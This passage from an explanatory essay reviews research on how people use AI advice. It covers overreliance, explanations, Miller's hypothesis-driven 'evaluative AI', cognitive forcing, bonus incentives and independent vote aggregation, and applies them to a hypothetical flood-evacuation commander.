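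In every one of those tests the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, so participants had little reason to read on and weren't necessarily careless. People generally took longer when the AI disagreed with them. But if people barely look at an explanation, an experiment can't show whether it would help someone who studied it.

Pay may also affect the results. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 crowdworker experiments on decisions with AI and found that 41 mentioned only a base payment, with no bonus. It warns that money, rather than the imagined stakes of the decision, can become participants' main motive. The maze experiments support this concern, since a larger bonus reduced overreliance.

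Professionals know more than crowdworkers and have more at stake, but they can still follow bad advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. An AI model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations that highlighted areas of the chest X-ray. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them, a difference that was not significant. Clinicians therefore had much the same trouble as crowdworkers in using explanations to catch an AI's mistakes, although no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

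There is little evidence about real outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, reports that most found benefits from combining clinicians and AI. But the studies usually measured short-term task performance rather than what happened to patients.

None of these experiments tested disaster managers, and their percentages are unlikely to apply to an evacuation, but the conditions behind the mixed results probably do. Relative skill largely determines whether a commander and a model together can beat the better of the two. If the model predicts floods much better than she does, many of her corrections will be mistakes, however good its explanations are. She has a good chance of catching its errors if she knows more about the local levees than the model accounts for.

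Whether an explanation adds anything to an AI's recommendation seems to depend more on whether a disaster manager can check the recommendation in the time available than on her expertise. Expertise helps when it gives her another way to test the advice. A commander who has seen levees fail may notice that a damage report doesn't fit what she sees at the site. In a type of flood she has never dealt with, she may be little better at judging the advice than a crowdworker is at judging fake reviews.

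High stakes should make a disaster manager more willing to check a model's advice, but they don't make the advice easier to check, and they may also make her more reluctant to overrule the model.

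## The view that AI should help people weigh options instead

A commander can be reluctant to overrule a flood model only if it makes a recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that AI tools for important decisions should usually not make recommendations. Instead, the person chooses an option to consider, and the tool gives evidence for and against it. Miller calls this evaluative AI, or hypothesis-driven support. The usual approach, in which a system recommends an answer and then explains it, is recommendation-driven.

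Miller compares the two approaches to two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind and then points out that idea's strengths and weaknesses. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But people often prefer things that don't help them, so the case for Prudence depends on how people make decisions.

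### From explaining an output to testing an idea

Miller's earlier survey was about how a system should explain its output. In the 2023 paper, Miller argues that the output is often the wrong thing to explain. For example, a doctor making a diagnosis is trying to explain a patient's symptoms, and the candidate explanations are diseases. If a tool recommends a diagnosis, she also has to work out why the AI chose it and whether to trust it. Miller thinks this is one reason explanations have such mixed effects on decisions. People fixate on the recommended option, and they cannot choose which other options the tool helps them examine.

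The proposal relies on later work by Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied fire commanders. It describes experts using intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few, then looking for evidence about each in turn. Miller also cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A commander who sees muddy water and thinks the levee is about to fail has already reached a conclusion, so the most useful thing a tool can show her may be evidence against it.

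Miller still thinks explanations should be contrastive, selective, causal and social, but no longer wants the contrast used to defend a recommendation. A contrastive explanation of a recommendation gives the reasons for it and the reasons against the alternatives. Miller now calls this persuasive, because it leaves out the reasons against the recommendation and the reasons for the alternatives. With evaluative AI, the person can compare any two options and see the reasons for and against each. This is a change from the earlier survey, which allowed that a more convincing explanation might sometimes be better than a more likely one.

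### The two designs at Eastside

Suppose the commander could evacuate Eastside, move people upstairs, or wait while engineers inspect the levee. The details about houses, roads and crews are invented.

| | Recommendation with explanation | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| First screen | Evacuate (score 80) | Three options, none recommended |
| Evacuate now | For: high river, damaged levee | For: high river, damaged levee. Against: only one sensor reports the damage, and the hospital would have to move at night |
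| Move people upstairs | Nothing, because the model covers only leaving and staying | For: most houses have two floors. Against: floodwater could cut people off for days |
| Wait for an inspection | Against: staying requires a sound levee or a low river | For: engineers can reach the levee in 40 minutes. Against: the main road out floods early |

The last column is more useful, but the flood model can't produce most of it from its two inputs. Someone would have to supply the other information and keep it up to date. The tool also doesn't settle how to weigh moving a hospital at night against the risk of a flood. Miller accepts that evaluative AI doesn't help determine how much each outcome matters to the people affected.

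Miller would also have the tool record the decision, the evidence for and against it, and why the person rejected the alternatives. If the Eastside commander recorded these while making her decision, her log would be less likely to contain reasons she thought of afterwards.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put numbers on evidence with a measure called the weight of evidence:

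$$W=\ln\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \text{not } h)}$$

Here *W* is the weight, *e* is one piece of information, *h* is a hypothesis such as "Eastside will flood", and "not *h*" covers all the alternatives. The information supports the hypothesis if the weight is positive and counts against it if the weight is negative.

Suppose 60% of districts that flooded had a damaged levee, compared with 15% of those that stayed dry. The ratio is 4, and its natural logarithm, the weight of the evidence, is 1.39. If 80% of the flooded districts and 40% of the dry ones had a high river, the ratio is 2 and the weight is 0.69. Adding the weights is the same as multiplying the ratios, so together they multiply the odds of a flood by 8. If one district in ten floods, the odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47%. A flood is still slightly less likely than not, even though both pieces of evidence favour it,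 so a screen that showed the evidence without the starting odds could easily mislead. Adding the weights also assumes that levee damage and river height are independent among flooded districts and among dry ones, which may be false if high rivers damage levees.

### Experiments on evaluative AI

Le and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison. They asked 302 people whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw an AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw only that evidence. The hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the prediction.

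| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score rewards people for being confident when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. The hypothesis-driven group scored significantly better than the other two. But even this group was overconfident, since someone who gave every answer a confidence of 50% would score 0.25. The houses were hard to judge, and the researchers had chosen them so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

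In a second experiment, 95 people explained their answers in writing. Those who saw evidence on all three prices mentioned the evidence more often than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had similar support.

A later experiment looked at the kinds of mistakes people make. Suppose two officials each review 20 past warnings, 10 of which came before a flood. One would have evacuated before 8 of the floods and in 4 of the other cases. The other would have evacuated before 6 floods and in 2 of the other cases. Both are right 14 times, but the first official requires less evidence. Signal detection theory separates this from the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart:

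$$d'=Z(H)-Z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[Z(H)+Z(F)]$$

*H* is the proportion of cases in which the official evacuates when a flood is coming, *F* is the proportion in which the official evacuates when no flood is coming, and *Z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Both officials have a sensitivity (*d′*) of 1.10. The criterion (*c*), which measures how much evidence a person needs before evacuating, is −0.29 for the first official and +0.29 for the second.

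Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. A simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the five designs they tested. But compared with having no AI, a plain recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Hypothesis-driven support lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant (*p* = 0.137). People who knew more about the task were better at spotting themes, but their criterion was no different. All the participants were laypeople, so the results are weak evidence about professionals.

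Requiring less evidence isn't always worse, though Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. Participants without AI were cautious and inclined to say that no theme was present. A forensic analyst who requires less evidence will accuse more innocent people, but a flood commander may prefer to require less because she will leave fewer people in a flood, even though she will also order more unnecessary evacuations.

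There is less evidence from professionals. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, had 16 spine surgeons and radiologists look for fractures in 18 X-rays, first alone and then with heatmaps supporting each of two opposing diagnoses. Experienced clinicians became more accurate on complex cases (*p* = 0.045), while less experienced ones benefited less. Looking a second time may have helped by itself, and the study had no comparison with an ordinary recommendation. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, describe a follow-up that adds this comparison, but every participant uses the ordinary recommendations first, so practice could make the opposing diagnoses seem more helpful than they are.

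### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing keeps the recommendation but makes people think before they see it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested versions in which people had to decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with simply explaining the recommendation, and the benefit was greatest for people who enjoy demanding thought. According to Miller, accuracy did not improve significantly, and participants liked these designs least. People who decide first may also become less willing to accept advice, even when it is good.

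Miller objects that cognitive forcing only makes Bluster pause before giving an opinion, because the explanation still covers only the recommended option. One variant shows the explanation but never the recommendation. In Gajos and Mamykina's study of nutrition decisions, people learned more this way than with no AI. The variant worked badly for house prices, where people shown only the explanation disagreed with 41.3% of the AI's correct predictions. Many seem to have ignored the explanation because they couldn't tell which price it supported.

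Paying people to think is another possibility. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that overreliance can be rational. Suppose a correct answer earns *γ*, a wrong one costs *β*, and working the answer out takes effort worth *λ*. Someone who wants the best return will accept the AI's answer whenever

$$P_{\text{AI}}\ \ge\ P_{\text{H}}-\frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

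where *P*_AI and *P*_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right. If a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and the effort is worth 1 penny, a person who would be right 70% of the time should accept advice that is right only 55% of the time.

Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants could accept the AI's suggestion or classify the picture themselves. Of the three groups, one earned a flat bonus for every picture they classified correctly themselves. Another earned a larger bonus, but only for pictures where the AI's confidence was low. All three groups could earn the same maximum.

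| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the suggestion without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly reduced reliance on the AI, but many people with the flat bonus chose to answer for themselves but then entered the AI's answer. The gains in accuracy are doubtful. The paper reports the overall gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant (*t* = 5.04), but the gain is only 0.09 standard deviations, which would give a *t* of about 0.5 on an ordinary test with 60 people in each group. The larger gain where people usually beat the AI would not be significant on such a test either.

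### Combining judgements without sharing them

People don't have to see the AI's advice at all. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, examine a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. When everyone's errors are independent, the expected accuracy is

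$$p_H\,p_{AI}+p_H^2\,(1-p_{AI})+(1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H$$

Suppose each official judges 70% of past flood warnings correctly, the model judges 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. A second official reviews a case only when the first official and the model disagree, which happens 38% of the time, and the majority decides. The first official and the model are both right in 56% of cases. The two officials outvote a wrong model in another 9.8%, and the second official and the model outvote a wrong first official in 16.8%. Decisions are therefore right in about 83% of cases, compared with 80% for the model alone.

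Real errors aren't independent, since two officials and a model may all rely on the same faulty sensor. Berger and colleagues therefore simulated the procedure using more than 41,000 decisions from earlier experiments. It beat ordinary AI advice in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Against advice with explanations, it did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in 2 and worse in 3. The 3 worse results all involved fake hotel reviews, which people can hardly tell from real ones, so the second person's vote helped little.

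The procedure does well because people are reluctant to change their answers. When the AI was right and the person had first disagreed, people who saw its advice switched to the correct answer only 34% of the time. A second person working independently agreed with the AI in 71% of such disagreements. When the AI was wrong, the procedure's accuracy was 11.9 points lower than with ordinary advice, but it was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

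The comparison isn't quite fair. The procedure adds a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the people given advice worked alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra person. The procedure also gives no reasons, so a commander whose colleague broke the tie would still need an explanation to give the residents.

### When there is little time

Weighing evidence usually takes longer than accepting a recommendation. Participants in Benk and Miller's experiment spent 48.5 seconds per decision with hypothesis-driven support and 28.9 with a plain recommendation, though Le and colleagues found no difference in time. Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person is accountable and has time to explore the options. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, sets similar limits.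 Evacuation orders fit this description, except that disaster managers sometimes lack the time.

The closest test of this kind of emergency comes from hospitals. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of badly injured children. The clinicians had 30 seconds after the spoken report ended to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases a screen collected the key findings as they came in. In others it also gave recommendations at the end, three-quarters of which were correct.

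| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information only, compared with no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations, compared with no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendations, compared with information only | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the second comparison was significant, and neither screen slowed the clinicians down. The recommendations may not have caused the improvement, so the result is uncertain evidence for keeping them in an emergency. Clinicians often settled on an answer before the report ended, while both screens still showed the same kind of information. Those early answers were 64% accurate in the cases with recommendations and 55% accurate in the cases with information only. These figures leave out wrong early answers that clinicians later corrected, but too few clinicians made such corrections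 to explain most of the gap. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between cases with right and wrong recommendations.

A disaster agency could do some of the weighing in advance, using an evaluative tool to work out what evidence would favour moving people upstairs over evacuating them. During the emergency, its managers would then need to check only a few facts. If the levee is already giving way, a clear recommendation is probably better. Miller accepts that Bluster can be useful when time is short.

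### When the AI is the better judge

Withholding a recommendation wastes good advice if the AI is much more accurate than the person. In the house-price experiment, the hypothesis-driven group agreed with wrong predictions 20.6 percentage points less often than people who saw the prediction, but disagreed with right ones 6.6 points more often. The AI was wrong half the time, so the gain outweighed the loss. With an AI that was right more than about 76% of the time, people would get more answers right by seeing its predictions, assuming they behaved the same way and everyone who rejected a wrong prediction chose the right price.

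Miller suggests a compromise for such cases. The person examines the options and chooses one, and the tool shows the options it rates most likely only if its assessment differs strongly from that choice. The commander still gets the warning, but may again worry about having to justify overruling the machine.

Another compromise is to let the AI rule out bad options and leave the person to choose among the rest. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, with 1,600 people playing a wildfire game. Each turn, players chose which burning square of a forest to put out. The AI scored every choice from 0 to 1 and allowed only those within a set distance of the best, with a little randomness added. If evacuating Eastside scored 1, evacuating only its lowest streets scored 0.95 and waiting scored 0.3, a distance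 of 0.1 would let the commander choose between the first two.

At the best setting, a distance of about 0.1, players did about 30% better than people playing without help and 2.3% better than the AI alone. Straitouri and colleagues found that setting by trying many, which may exaggerate the small lead over the AI. They also call the game a toy. Still, players with help beat an AI that was much better than people playing alone, and they didn't have to judge when to trust it. But they had less control than someone using Miller's tool. They couldn't choose a square that the AI had ruled out, whereas a user of Miller's tool can still examine an option that it rates as unlikely. A commander who knew that a bridge had just collapsed would need a way to override the list.

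### Choosing the evidence

A tool can steer people without recommending anything, because someone has to decide what counts as evidence and how prominently to show it. One surgical resident in Mastrianni and colleagues' study worried that the screen could put "emphasis on the wrong piece of information". In the house-price experiment, the model's prediction was the price with the most evidence in its favour, so people could work it out by adding up the evidence. For one expensive house, all the evidence supported a medium price and strong evidence counted against a high one. Le and colleagues report that all the participants chose medium.

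Recommendations also steer people, but more openly than evidence does. Someone who follows a recommendation knows that she is relying on the machine, whereas someone who has weighed misleading evidence may believe that the judgement was entirely her own. An inquiry may believe this too, and hold her responsible for a choice that the tool largely determined.

The best protection is to let people question individual pieces of evidence. Le and colleagues suggest multiplying the weight of each piece of evidence by a number for how much the person thinks it matters. A doctor examining a photograph of a mole could set the weight for "dense hair" to zero. If the Eastside commander distrusts the levee sensor, she can do the same with its damage report. The remaining evidence then only doubles the odds of a flood, and the probability falls from 47% to 18%. She can see how much depends on one sensor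 and decide whether to send someone to look at the levee. But this only works for evidence on the screen. If the tool has no data on the age of the levee, she has to know enough to ask about it.
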